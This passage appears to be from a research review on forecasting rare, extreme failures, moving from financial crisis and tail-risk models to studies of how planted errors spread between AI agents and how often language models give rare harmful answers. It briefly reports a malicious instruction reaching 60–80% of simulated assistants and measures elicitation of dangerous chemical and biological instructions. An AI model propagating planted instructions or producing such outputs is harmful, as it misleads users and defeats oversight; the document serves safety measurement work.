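The right-hand side approaches zero as λ does. The true forecast may still have the best expected score, but a forecast with the wrong tail can have an expected score as close to the true forecast's as we like.

If both distributions are pure power laws that start at a loss of one unit, and λ is 1%, the mixture overstates the chance of a loss above 1,000 units by a factor of about 10,000. Yet its expected logarithmic score is only 0.0005 per observation worse than the true forecast's, whereas a forecast that used F alone would be worse by 0.43. Several thousand losses would be needed before the true forecast reliably scored better than the mixture. With a λ of 0.1%, the mixture still overstates the chance of a loss above 1,000 units by a factor of 1,000, and the gap in scores is 30 times smaller.

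Brehmer and Strokorb point out that users rarely need the tail index for its own sake. They need quantities such as expected shortfall or the loss with a 1% chance of being exceeded. A scoring rule can assess such a loss on its own, and expected shortfall together with it. This is a good reason to ask modellers for a loss at a stated probability, but if that probability is 1% per year, the wait for data is no shorter.

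Bladt and Øhlenschlæger (2026), in *Scoring Rules with Normalized Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference*, found a partial way around the theorem. They divide each of the k largest losses by the (k+1)th largest and score only these ratios. As the sample grows, the ratios come from further out in the tail, where the tail index determines their distribution. In simulations with a true index of 1, they compared four candidate values between 0.67 and 1.25. With 1,000 observations, the method did not clearly favour the right one. With 100,000, it chose correctly in all 100 runs for one type of distribution, but for another it did so consistently only when k was small relative to the sample.

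The method could hardly do much better, because choosing the index with the best logarithmic score gives the same answer as Hill's estimator, whose error falls only with the square root of k, the number of largest observations used. When Bladt and Øhlenschlæger applied it to 1,340 American claims for injuries in car accidents, an index of 1, which implies an infinite expected claim, scored as well as an index of 1.25, which implies a finite one.

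### What tail calibration can check

Another approach checks whether a forecast's probabilities for extreme events match what happens, without ranking it against other forecasts. Forecasts can pass the standard checks of this kind and still be wrong about extremes. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, therefore developed a check for the tail alone. They also proved that Brehmer and Strokorb's result still holds when several scoring rules are used at once.

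Their check has two parts. For occurrence, the tester adds up the probabilities that the forecasts gave to exceeding a high threshold and divides the actual number of exceedances by this sum. The ratio should be close to 1. For severity, the tester looks only at outcomes y above the threshold t and calculates

z = (F(y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t)),

where F(y) is the forecast probability of an outcome no larger than y. If the forecasts are right, the values of z spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they bunch near 1, the actual extremes were worse than the forecasts implied.

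Allen and colleagues tried this on 81,548 one-day rainfall forecasts for 112 European weather stations. They corrected the raw forecasts with either a logistic distribution or a generalized extreme value distribution, which allows for heavier tails. The logistic version's average score was about 1% better, but the tail check showed that it badly underestimated heavy rain. The generalized extreme value version did much better on the tail check, although it failed the severity test at a threshold of 5 mm and narrowly failed the occurrence test at 15 mm. Roughly one past measurement in 200 was above 15 mm, so even the highest threshold left some 400 cases to test.

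With that much data, forecasters can use the checks routinely. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) applied both parts to forecasts of extreme heat. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) proposed penalising a model for errors in the tail during training.

A crisis model would be much harder to reject. Suppose its yearly probabilities for 131 years add up to 2.5 worldwide crises, and five occur. The occurrence ratio is 2, but even if the model were correct, five or more crises would occur about 11% of the time. For severity, suppose the model uses a tail index of 3 and the true index is 1.5. Even the most powerful test for a pure power law needs 13 crises above the threshold for an 80% chance of rejecting the model. At one worldwide crisis every 26 years, that would take about 340 years.

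Tests of tail calibration also can't check a tail beyond the largest events in the data. The formal definition concerns thresholds that rise without limit, but a real test can only use thresholds that some observed events exceed. For example, in a sample of 1,000 losses, the forecast that mixes in 1% of the heavier distribution predicts two losses above 10 units when the true average is one, and no test could reliably detect that difference.

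### The forecaster's dilemma

Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) showed in *Forecaster's Dilemma* that if we judge forecasts only when disaster strikes, always predicting disaster becomes a worthwhile strategy. Asking who saw a disaster coming, as people do afterwards, is therefore a bad way to choose a forecaster.

In a simulation of 10,000 outcomes, each outcome was the sum of a part that a good forecaster could know and a larger part that nobody could. The perfect forecaster reported the knowable part. The extremist knew just as much but always added 2.5 to it. Over all outcomes, the extremist's average squared error was 6.96, against 0.67 for the perfect forecaster. Among the largest 5% of outcomes, however, the extremist had the lower error, 1.61 against 2.12.

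This happens because chance accounts for much of the size of extreme outcomes. When the outcome is 2, the perfect forecast averages 0.67 and the extremist's averages 3.17, so the extremist is usually closer. The effect is strongest when outcomes are hard to predict, as crises are, and disappears when they are predictable enough.

Judging forecasts only after crises rewards forecasters who exaggerate the risk. Suppose crises strike in 2% of years. One economist gives a probability of 2% every year and another gives 90%. In a crisis year, the second looks far better. But over a century with two crises, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome (counting a crisis as 1 and a calm year as 0) is 0.02 for the first and 0.79 for the second. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes this incentive. Forecasters can exaggerate without risk if nobody checks their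 forecasts when no crisis comes.

Forecasters who do not exaggerate can face serious consequences. An earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009, and in 2012 a court sentenced six scientists and an official to six years in prison over the failure to warn the public. The scientists were acquitted on appeal, and Italy's supreme court upheld their acquittal in 2015.

One safe alternative is to sort by the forecast instead of the outcome, for example by taking every year in which an economist put the risk above 20% and counting how many led to a crisis. Another is to use a proper scoring rule that gives more weight to the tail but still counts every case. Under one such rule, the extremist in the simulation fell back to last place, with a penalty of 0.575 against 0.018 for the perfect forecaster. But a third forecaster, who knew only the long-run distribution of outcomes,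 scored 0.019, so the rule barely distinguished real foresight from none. In several of Lerch and colleagues' experiments, ordinary scores detected a wrong distribution at least as well as weighted ones, because giving more weight to a few extreme events adds no information.

### Risk models in a crisis

Banks have tested their market risk models for decades. The usual measure is value at risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only 1% of days. A backtest counts the days on which losses exceeded this value, which should be about ten in 1,000 for a good model.

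Passing such a test is weak evidence about crises, so Danielsson, James and colleagues (2014), in *Model Risk of Risk Models*, compared models with one another instead. They applied six standard methods to American share prices from 1974 to 2012 and, for each day, divided the highest value at risk by the lowest. Since banks used all six methods and had no clear way to choose between them, the ratio should have stayed close to 1.

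The ratio averaged 1.76 for the S&P 500 share index, but reached 9.52 around the crash of 1987 and 6.74 in the recession that began in December 2007. Among 439 financial companies, half had at least one day with a ratio above 7.6. Danielsson and colleagues also simulated randomly weighted portfolios of large financial companies. For these portfolios, the models disagreed significantly more during the crises of 1987, 1998 and 2008 than in the year before each.

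The ratio between the models' forecasts doesn't show which model is best, and six models that agree may all be wrong. But when one forecast is nine times another, at least one of them must be far off, and this is clear without waiting for another crisis. The forecasts differ partly because some methods respond to a jump in volatility within days while others average over four years. Knowing this is little help to a supervisor who has to set a capital requirement during a crisis and gets a different answer from each method.

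Measures of systemic risk are even harder to backtest because they concern a bank and the whole system together. CoVaR, for instance, is the loss that the financial system has a 1% chance of exceeding on a day that is among a given bank's worst 1%. A tester should therefore expect such an exceedance on only one day in 10,000, or about once every 40 years. Distinguishing a 1% chance from a 2% chance requires about 800 of the bank's worst days, or more than 300 years of data. Modellers can use less extreme days, but those days provide less information about crises.

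A related measure, marginal expected shortfall, is a bank's average loss on the market's bad days, typically the worst 5%. Danielsson and colleagues found that models disagreed less about it than about value at risk, which they attribute to its milder threshold. But Leeuwenkamp (2023), in *Making heads or tails of systemic risk measures*, concluded that it is not suitable for measuring extreme risks.

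### Predicting that risk is raised, and predicting how large a crisis will be

In *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the 2008 Crisis* (2009), the economists Andrew Rose and Mark Spiegel tested whether more than 60 proposed causes were connected to how badly the crisis hit 107 countries. They measured the damage using output, share prices, credit ratings and exchange rates. The proposed causes, which included rising property prices, trade imbalances and weak regulation, could all have been observed by 2006. Most had no reliable connection to the damage. Rose and Spiegel concluded that this gave reason to doubt early-warning systems, which would also have to predict when a crisis would strike.

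Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues (2022) were more optimistic about predicting when crises occur in *Predictable Financial Crises*. When credit and asset prices had both grown rapidly over three years, among either businesses or households, the probability of a financial crisis within the next three years was about 40%, compared with about 7% in normal times. According to Advisor Perspectives' *financial crises are predictable* (2022), the researchers called such booms the "red zone" and used data covering 42 countries from 1950 to 2016.

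These findings are compatible because they concern different questions. Rose and Spiegel compared the damage to countries in one worldwide crisis. Greenwood and colleagues compared periods with and without a credit boom over 67 years to see whether a crisis followed. A credit boom could be a good predictor of a crisis and still explain little about why the crisis harms one country far more than another.

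The prediction about timing is also much easier to test. Telling a 40% probability from a 7% one by the usual standards takes about ten independent booms. Booms cluster across countries, as crises do, but ten separate episodes could still accumulate within a few decades. The 40% and 7% are frequencies in the historical data, so booms after 2016 would provide a cleaner test than the ones that helped establish the pattern.

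A forecast of raised risk can be useful without an estimate of the tail. In the 2020 version of the paper, Greenwood and colleagues argued that their results favour policies that "lean against the wind" of credit booms, such as making banks hold more capital during them. Six in ten warnings would not lead to a crisis within three years, so a regulator has to weigh the cost of false alarms. But the regulator doesn't need to know whether the worst possible crisis would cost 20% or 100% of a year's output.

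An insurer or a bank supervisor who needs the 1-in-250-year loss has to know how large crises can get. If a boom makes crises about six times as likely and leaves their severity unchanged, it also makes a crisis of any given size about six times as likely. Knowing this relative risk doesn't reduce the uncertainty about the absolute risk. If the normal chance of a ruinous crisis is somewhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 per year, a boom raises it to somewhere between about 1 in 1,700 and 1 in 17, and the highest estimate is still 100 times the lowest. The assumption that severity stays the same also needs testing, which would require a record of large crises after booms.

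### Other countries, later years and simulated worlds

Instead of waiting centuries for more crises, modellers can fit a model to some countries and test it on the rest. If it passes, the relationship it found is not peculiar to the countries used to fit it. For example, a model fitted to 23 of the countries that had crises in 2007–08 might predict the 24th country's losses well. But the data from the other 23 would already show that a worldwide crisis was under way, which nobody knew in 2006, so the model's success would not support its estimate of how often such crises happen.

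Testing a model on later years is more demanding because the financial system has changed and the events are new. Danielsson and colleagues illustrate this with JP Morgan's shares, whose daily volatility was 1.0% before the 2008 crisis, 5.2% during it and 2.1% afterwards. A model that ignored these shifts would have understated the risk before the crisis and overstated it afterwards. Passing a test on later years is the best available evidence that a relationship will last, but each new worldwide crisis adds only one observation.

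Danielsson and colleagues argue that having predicted the 2008 crisis is not enough to validate a method, because it is a single case. A worthless indicator can get one case right by luck. Suppose economists had published 100 worthless indicators before 2008, each with an independent 5% chance of giving a warning at the right time. On average five would be right, and the chance of at least one being right is over 99%. To guard against this, modellers can publish their indicator and its threshold in advance and count every later warning, including the false ones.

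A forecast can also look like a false alarm because regulators acted on it and prevented the crisis. A tester would have to record what the regulators did and estimate what would have happened if they had not acted, and that estimate would depend on a model.

A modeller can get around the short historical record by simulating 100,000 years of crises from a known process, giving a forecasting method 100 years of them, and comparing its answer with the truth. Hoga's simulations of bank losses are a test of this kind, and researchers have tested a fragility index on simulated economies. A method that cannot recover the tail when its own assumptions hold is unlikely to do so when they don't. Success shows that the method works if the real system resembles the simulation. The simulation cannot test this resemblance, particularly in how banks or other units behave under extreme stress, because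 the modeller had to assume that behaviour to build it.

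## Measuring how failures pass between AI agents

Researchers can test AI agents in ways that supervisors cannot test banks. They can give the same agents the same task a hundred times, plant an error in half the runs, and compare the results. They can therefore measure some of the behaviour that modellers of banking crises have to assume. Of three studies from 2026, one mapped the routes along which faults could spread in real software projects, and the other two tracked planted errors through small teams of agents.

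### Routes between coding agents

Coding agents propose changes to a project's files, and each change stays open until someone merges or rejects it. In Russo's model, a fault can pass between two changes in contention, meaning they are open at the same time and touch the same file. For example, after a colleague merges a faulty change, an agent may update its copy of the code, see a test fail, and adapt its own work to the fault.

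The probability q that a fault crosses such a link is the product of three probabilities: that the second change is exposed to the fault, that its agent builds the fault in, and that nobody notices. If these were 50%, 20% and 40%, q would be 4%.

The other quantity in the formula R = qκ is the mean excess degree κ, the average number of onward links that a fault finds after crossing one. Let k be the number of changes with which a given change contends. A fault that follows links arrives at a change with a probability proportional to k, and then has k − 1 links left to try. Averaging over all changes gives

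κ = (⟨k²⟩ − ⟨k⟩)/⟨k⟩,

where ⟨k⟩ is the mean of k and ⟨k²⟩ is the mean of its square.

Suppose ten changes form a ring, and each contends only with its two neighbours. Every k is 2, so κ = (4 − 2)/2 = 1, and R cannot exceed 1 even if every link transmits the fault. In the earlier example of a large rewrite that overlaps with nine other changes, ⟨k⟩ is 1.8, but ⟨k²⟩ is (81 + 9)/10 = 9. So κ is (9 − 1.8)/1.8 = 4, and the threshold is 1/κ, or 25%.

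The threshold 1/κ applies to a large network with these proportions of k and otherwise random links. Among the ten changes, a fault can travel at most two links before there are no new changes to reach. Russo therefore calls 1/κ a reference threshold.

### Thresholds in 2,731 repositories

Russo calculated κ from public records of 33,105 agent-written changes in 2,731 repositories (which store a project's code and its history). The changes were opened between December 2024 and July 2025 and formed 42,600 contending pairs. In 2,259 repositories, there was no contention, or too little for a fault to travel onward. The other 472 have a threshold, which tends to be lower where agents submit more changes.

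| Repositories | Number | Median κ | Median threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| All with a threshold | 472 | 1.8 | 56% |
| With at least 30 changes | 127 | 5.4 | 19% |
| With at least 100 changes | 29 | 13.3 | 7.5% |
| Most contended | 1 | 283 | 0.35% |

The typical repository looks safe, but most changes are made in repositories that look less safe. Thirteen repositories have thresholds below 5%, and they contain 14,080 changes, or 42.5% of the total. Among the 26,664 changes in repositories that have a threshold, the median change is in a repository with a threshold of 4.1%. One coding product wrote 95.9% of the changes in the thirteen repositories, compared with 65.8% overall, so the finding largely reflects how people use that product.

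These thresholds describe opportunities that built up over seven months. One change contended with 731 others over its lifetime, but no repository ever had more than 139 changes open at once. A team would have to calculate κ for the changes open today to know its current risk.

The threshold also depends on which types of file are counted. In the most contended repository, 96% of contention involves documentation and the settings for automatic tests, which may transmit faults less often than program code. Counting only code in that repository lowers κ from 283 to 25 and raises the threshold to about 4%. The overall pattern is more robust, since ten of the thirteen repositories still have thresholds below 5% when only code is counted.

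### The unmeasured probability

Russo measured κ but not q, so the study gives the threshold for each repository but not how far the repository is from it. Where the threshold is 4.1%, the records are consistent with a q of either 2% or 6%. A q of 2% would put R at about 0.5, and faults would soon die out, while a q of 6% would put R at about 1.5, and a single fault could spread through much of the project.

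Russo did try to measure q in a pilot that replayed 20 pairs of contending changes. The plan was to plant a fault where the first change had been at work, apply the second change, and see whether the project's own tests caught the fault. None of the 20 pairs gave a usable measurement:

- Three could not be reconstructed.
- In three, the two changes did not fit together.
- Seven offered no suitable place for a fault, often because the first change had touched only settings or declarations.
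- In three, the second change collided with the planted fault.
- In two, the tests were already failing.
- Two had no tests that could run.

We cannot infer the size of q from this, and choosing better pairs would not fully solve the problem, because the mechanism depends on an agent reacting to a fault, which a recorded change cannot do. Russo therefore proposes experiments in which live agents build on faulty code. After each agent finishes, the experimenter repairs the original fault and runs a hidden test to see whether the error survives in the agent's own work. This would measure how often agents build faults into their work, which is one of the three factors in q.

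A direct estimate of q would also need many trials. Russo's illustrative plan for a larger study uses 400 successful trials. If the true q were 4%, 400 trials would give a 95% interval of about 2% to 6%. In a repository with a threshold of 4.1%, R could then be from 0.5 to 1.4.

Even a precise estimate of R would not give the probability of a cascade. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) simulated errors in a network of 32 agents and counted a run as a cascade if at least seven were affected. Cascades occurred in 4.6% of runs at an R of 0.64 and in 19.6% at an R of 1.20. In a system of that size, the risk rises gradually as R passes 1.

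### When the formula misleads

The formula uses a single q for all links, so multiplying the average q by κ understates R if q is higher on links into heavily contended changes. Suppose a large network has the same proportions as the rewrite example, with half of all links leading into changes with a k of 9 and half into changes with a k of 1. If q is 30% for the first half and 10% for the second, the average is 20%, and multiplying it by a κ of 4 gives an R of 0.8. But only the changes with a k of 9 have onward links, eight each, so the true R is 0.5 × 30% × 8 = 1.2.

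A repository can also have a low κ overall but contain a part where faults spread more easily. Suppose a tenth of the changes form a core in which each change contends with three others at random, and the rest form isolated pairs. The overall κ is 0.5, so the formula implies that no fault could sustain its spread. Within the core, however, κ is 2 and the threshold is 50%.

The formula also ignores the order of events. For example, three changes, A, B and C, might touch the same file and open in that order, each overlapping with the next. If a fault passes only when an agent updates its work after a merge, a fault in A can reach B and then C, but a fault in C can reach neither. With a q of 50%, the expected cascade has 1.75 members if it starts in A and exactly one if it starts in C, even though the network of links is the same.

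Russo checked the formula in 2,160 simulation runs on artificial networks. In the largest networks modelled on the data, spread became self-sustaining at a q about 14% higher than the formula gives. Russo warns against concluding that the formula also underestimates the threshold in real networks. The artificial networks averaged 96 links per change, compared with 2.6 in the real ones, and dense cores and time order could move the true threshold in either direction.

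The model assumes that transmission on one link is independent of transmission on others. A faulty AI model update that made every agent more likely to accept errors on the same day would violate this assumption. The model also covers only one route, and faults can travel through messages too. Russo found 4,674 messages from agents on changes they had not written, about 11 for every 100 contending pairs. By the study's own rule, fewer than 10 per 100 would support the premise that agents interact mainly through shared code, so the result narrowly missed the threshold.

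### Predictions that could fail

Russo derives three propositions from the model. The first is that, in repositories similar enough to the random network, spread becomes self-sustaining at the reference threshold, within a tolerance declared in advance.

The second is that the threshold falls as repositories grow, so review practices that suffice for a small project may fail in a large one. This would follow if k's tail is heavy enough that ⟨k²⟩ keeps rising as changes accumulate, which requires a tail index below 2. Russo's fit implies an index of about 1.1, but the fit uses only 155 changes from 18 repositories, and resampling whole repositories gives an interval from 0.7 to 2.9. The sample is too small to show whether the index is below 2, just as a handful of banking crises would be.

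The third proposition, which Russo labels a conjecture, is that near the threshold, cascade sizes from small and large repositories follow the same curve once rescaled. If so, incidents would have no typical size, and a team that planned for the average incident would underestimate the largest.

Overloaded reviewers would also cause failures to rise suddenly as agents do more work at once, so that pattern alone would not confirm the threshold model. Comparing repositories with similar review capacity, workload and q but different contention could separate the two explanations. The threshold model predicts that failures will jump at different levels of concurrent work in these repositories, while the overload explanation predicts the same level.

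If the threshold model is right and R is close to 1, controlling the links between changes should prevent more spread than restraining individual agents. One candidate rule is to admit new changes only while the κ of the open changes stays below 1/q. This rule needs an estimate of q, which may become outdated because agents can start using a connection in new ways after someone measures it.

### Fitting rates of spread in small teams

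Laboratory experiments can observe transmission because the researchers know which error they planted. *From Spark to Fire* follows one planted item through a team of agents and records who has taken it up after each round of messages. If sᵢ(t) is the probability that agent i carries the item in round t, the model is

sᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) [1 − ∏(1 − βsⱼ(t))],

where the product covers every agent j whose messages agent i reads. The transmission rate β is the chance that one carrier passes the item to one reader in a round, and the recovery rate δ is the chance that a carrier drops it. With a β of 0.4, an agent that reads two carriers has a 1 − 0.6² = 64% chance of taking up the item.

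The main fit used teams of five agents over five rounds, with 20 trials for each of four layouts. The planted item was a random codeword, and an agent counted as infected if its output contained that exact codeword.

| Layout | Transmission β | Recovery δ | Final share infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star: a coordinator exchanges messages with four workers | 0.67 | 0 | 100% |
| Chain: each agent reads only the one before | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
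| Chain with some links back | 0.85 | 0.02 | 82% |
| Everyone reads everyone | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

The fitted curves typically miss the observed shares by three to seven percentage points, but this is weak evidence for the formula because each fit adjusts two parameters to only four comparisons between model and data. The study also tested a version of the formula that adds up an agent's exposures instead of treating them as separate chances. In three of the four layouts, the fitted β for this version was 1, the highest value allowed, which shows only that the formula could not match the data with a β below that limit.

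β ranges from 0.37 to 0.92 across layouts, but it should be roughly the same in all of them if it described the agents alone. A β measured in a chain would therefore be a poor guide to a team in which everyone reads everyone. Part of the variation may arise because the fit starts by giving every agent the team's average infection after the first round, which discards information about who carried the codeword.

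A small team of agents can fail almost completely while it is below this model's theoretical threshold. In the model, a small error should grow if βρ exceeds δ, where ρ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that records who reads whom. For five agents who all read one another, ρ is 4. For a one-way chain, ρ is 0, so the condition is never met, yet the codeword reached 92% of the agents in the chain. The condition tests whether an error grows by circulating, but an error can spread through a chain by passing through each agent once.

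A codeword carries no meaning, so the study also planted an outdated notice about a change of data source in teams of three or four agents, built with six popular frameworks. In five frameworks every agent came to rely on the notice, and in the sixth an average of 89% did. The starting point made a large difference in the two star-shaped teams. An error planted in the coordinator infected every agent, while one planted in a worker infected an average of only 10% of the team in one framework and 16% in the other.

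When the study fitted its model to records of deliberate attacks, the typical error rose to about 17 percentage points, and β was 0.22 in one star-shaped framework and 0.47 in the other. The study describes its risk indicator as "not a deployment guarantee or calibrated risk predictor".

### Predicting a team from its members

*From Spark to Fire* can estimate β only from observations of a whole team. *From Local Errors to System Failures* measures how each agent responds to errors and uses these responses to predict what the team will do. Its method, called REPA, runs every question twice, once normally and once with a planted error. A separate language model compares the two runs and scores how much each agent's input and output changed, from 0 to 1. The planted errors are of four kinds, including factual errors and invented content.

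For each agent, REPA then estimates how differences in the messages the agent receives combine into a difference in its input, and how much of that difference appears in its output. It predicts the difference in the final answer by multiplying these effects along each path through the team and adding the results. Suppose there is only one kind of error, and a planted difference of 0.5 reaches two agents that each pass on 80% of it. A third agent averages their messages, so its input differs by 0.4. If it passes on half of that, the final answer differs by 0.2.

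The main tests used three Qwen models, from 9 to 122 billion parameters, in six kinds of workflow, such as a sequence, a vote and a debate. The agents answered questions that required them to combine facts from several Wikipedia articles. REPA ranked different conditions by how strongly they would respond, and on questions not used for fitting, its ranking had an average correlation of 0.84 with the measured ranking. For a regression that related the planted error to the final output and ignored the steps in between, the correlation was 0.47.

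REPA predicted the size of the effect much less well. Its average error was 0.23 on the scale from 0 to 1, hardly better than the direct regression's 0.25. Across ten subject areas, the average error ranged from 0.02 for questions about DNA to 0.49. For photosynthesis, the ranking was good (a correlation of 0.82) but the average error was 0.39. The ranking may be enough for a developer choosing between two designs, but someone calibrating a cascade model also needs the size, because they can know that one workflow is more fragile than another without knowing whether R is 0.5 or 1.5 in either.

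The scores depend on the observer. In one check, the observer's agreement with two stronger models, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.87 for factual errors, 0.60 for invented content, and lower for the other two kinds. The predictions used an older scoring procedure that this check did not cover. In that procedure, the observer also received information about the planted error, with an instruction not to treat that information as evidence. Having it could have made the scores more regular than the agents' real behaviour.

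Collecting the data takes less time than waiting for crises. In a test with six agent roles, increasing the number of measurements per role from five to 100 narrowed the spread of the estimates to about a fifth of its original size, roughly as expected for independent samples. An agent's average response to a given kind of error can therefore be estimated in practice, at least for small planted errors on questions like these. REPA assumes that doubling the error doubles the response, so it cannot represent an agent that copes with small errors but fails under large ones.

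The experiments also compared a common shock with contagion. When the same factual error reached every agent that read the shared input, the share of correct final answers fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the model. When the error entered through a single agent, it fell by about 2 to 4 points. The common shock was several times more damaging for these teams, which matches what Elsinger, Lehar and Summer found for Austrian banks.

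### Three definitions of failure

The two laboratory studies seem to disagree. In *From Spark to Fire*, a single planted error took over nearly every team, while in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, teams mostly withstood it. Their different definitions of failure probably explain much of the difference. *From Spark to Fire* counts agents that repeat or rely on a planted text. In its framework experiment, that text came with the first agent's own instructions, and the other agents had little reason to doubt it. The accuracy figures in *From Local Errors to System Failures* count wrong final answers, and the other agents in that study still had the correct evidence.

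| | Russo | *From Spark to Fire* | *From Local Errors to System Failures* |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as failure | A fault that enters another change; none observed | An agent repeats or relies on a planted item | Change in an agent's output, scored from 0 to 1; separately, a wrong final answer |
| Scale | 33,105 changes; number of agents unknown | Teams of 3 to 5 agents | Small teams; six roles in the stability test |
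| Time covered | Seven months of records | Five rounds of messages in the main fit | One question at a time |
| Measured | Contention, and κ from it | Share of agents infected in each round | Changes in each agent's input and output |
| Fitted | Nothing about transmission | β and δ | How each agent combines and passes on differences |
| Assumed | Random links; one q for all of them | Constant rates, the same for all agents | Responses proportional to the error |

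None of the three observed a large cascade. Russo's records contain no information about which faults spread, and the largest cascade in the *From Spark to Fire* fit reached all five agents in the team. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the error would have stopped at ten agents or reached a thousand in a larger team.

Other studies have used simulations to go somewhat further. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) measured how single agents respond to what their neighbours believe, then simulated populations of 30. In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), a malicious instruction reached 60–80% of the assistants in the larger simulated environments.

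Measured rates can be compared with a threshold of 1 only if they exclude each agent's influence on itself. *Contagion Networks* (2026) measured how strongly three agents passed on preferences about how to evaluate work, and most of the rates were between about 0.14 and 0.21. The paper reports a system-wide value of 1.39 and concludes that the preferences would cascade if all the agents were connected. But that value includes a 1 for each agent's tendency to keep its own preference. Without it, the value comparable to R is 0.39, well below 1.

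Inserting a laboratory β into Russo's formula would be equally misleading. The lowest rate from the codeword experiment, 0.37, and a threshold of 4.1% would give an R of 9. But the formula needs q, the chance that a fault survives exposure, an agent's own judgement and review, whereas β is the chance that an agent repeats a codeword from messages it has to read. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues more generally that the reproduction number, its equivalent of R, has to be estimated for each deployment and cannot be inferred from tests of how often agents do harm in a single step.

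## From measured agents to an estimate of system-wide failure

An ecosystem that has never had a systemic crisis still consists of agents that researchers can test. If they know how each agent behaves and how the agents are connected, they could calculate how often a large cascade should occur without waiting for one. Nuclear safety assessments work in a similar way. The argument for calibrating an ecosystem in this way has four premises:

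- Researchers measure the agents under the conditions that matter in a crisis.
- Their list of the channels through which agents affect one another is complete.
- The agents and the models behind them stay the same long enough for the measurements to remain valid.
- The rule for combining the measurements holds at the scale of the whole ecosystem.

One false premise can make the estimate badly wrong. For example, nuclear assessments that left out earthquakes missed much of the risk.

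### Forecasting the rare outputs of one model

The simplest case is a single language model that answers unrelated questions. A developer can test thousands of queries before release, but users may send billions, and some of those may cause failures that never appeared in testing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to estimate how bad the worst of these queries will be.

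A model can answer the same query differently each time, so a query that it refuses a hundred times in a row may still get dangerous instructions once in a million attempts. Jones and colleagues call the chance of a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability, p. For one specific harmful sentence, they can calculate p from the probabilities that the model assigns to each successive word, even if the model never writes the sentence during the test. Each query then gets a probability instead of a pass or fail.

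The next step is to convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and keep the ten highest scores. Extreme-value theory suggests that, under fairly general conditions, the highest scores follow

ln P(score > ψ) ≈ aψ + b,

which is a straight line with slope a and intercept b. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten scores and extend it to the rarer queries that a large deployment will contain.

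For example, suppose one query in 100 has a p of at least 10^(−6), and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 10^(−4). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and if the line is straight, it shrinks by another third with every tenfold increase in the number of queries. One query in 10,000 then has a p of at least 0.2%, one in 100,000 at least 1.7%, and one in a million at least 6.5%. A developer who saw no harmful answer in 1,000 queries should expect a million queries to include one that produces a harmful answer about once in 15 attempts.

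Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries that asked for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the results from sets up to three orders of magnitude larger. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest p among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value in 86% of cases.

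Across all the sizes tested, 72% of forecasts of the highest p came that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. For multiple-choice questions about misaligned actions, such as seeking power, the average error was only 0.05 on the probability scale.

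These results support extrapolation over about three orders of magnitude, but going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones would require six. Jones and colleagues also drew their evaluation and deployment queries from the same source, and did not study what happens when users start asking different questions.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic and measured the chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The worst-case forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen for its large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low for a set only eight times as big.

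Schwarzer and Niekum explain that the forecast is accurate only if the line stays straight out to the size of the deployment and the test set includes the kinds of prompt that cause the worst failures. Suppose one prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to comply with a harmful request. A test set of a million prompts has a 99% chance of containing none of these, but a deployment with ten billion will contain about a hundred. If the model's responses to these rare prompts are unrelated to its responses to the others, no method could infer their effect from the test set. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose training the model itself until the forecast becomes accurate. The training reduced the squared error on toxic prompts by a factor of about three. Bank supervisors have no comparable way to make banks easier to forecast.

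Measuring p also now takes fewer samples. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sample answers from a deliberately unsafe version of a model, in which harmful answers are common. They then weight each answer by how likely the original model was to give it, relative to the unsafe version. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than testing the original model directly, and the results helped predict average and worst-case harm on new queries. But innocent rewording could change a query's probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording may not apply to another.

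For even rarer outputs, with probabilities between 10^(−5) and 10^(−9), *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that removing the correlations between a model's internal signals does not make the signals independent. An estimate that treats them as independent tends to be too high for rare events.

### Why interacting agents are harder to forecast

The chance of failure is easier to estimate for separate queries because one bad answer does not change the next query. If the elicitation probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…. But when agents interact, one agent's output becomes another's input, so a failure changes what the others respond to. A test set collected on ordinary days will contain few of the messages that agents would exchange during a cascade.

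A cascade forecast also needs the chance that many agents fail together. Suppose each of 1,000 agents fails on one day in 1,000. If their failures are independent, the chance that 50 or more fail on the same day is less than 1 in 10^60. If a shared flaw causes all the failures, all 1,000 agents fail together on one day in 1,000. Tests of individual agents would give the same failure rate in both cases.

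Researchers can detect some of this dependence by giving several agents the same questions. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.68 between the errors of agents running on the same model, and 0.40 between those of agents on different models. By the formula for effective sample size, ten agents then count as about 1.4 independent forecasters in the first case and 2.2 in the second. A market of ten agents on one model gave the right answer 67.6% of the time, slightly less often than a single agent (70.2%). These correlations were measured on ordinary mistakes, and they could be higher or lower in the rare conditions that cause a crisis.

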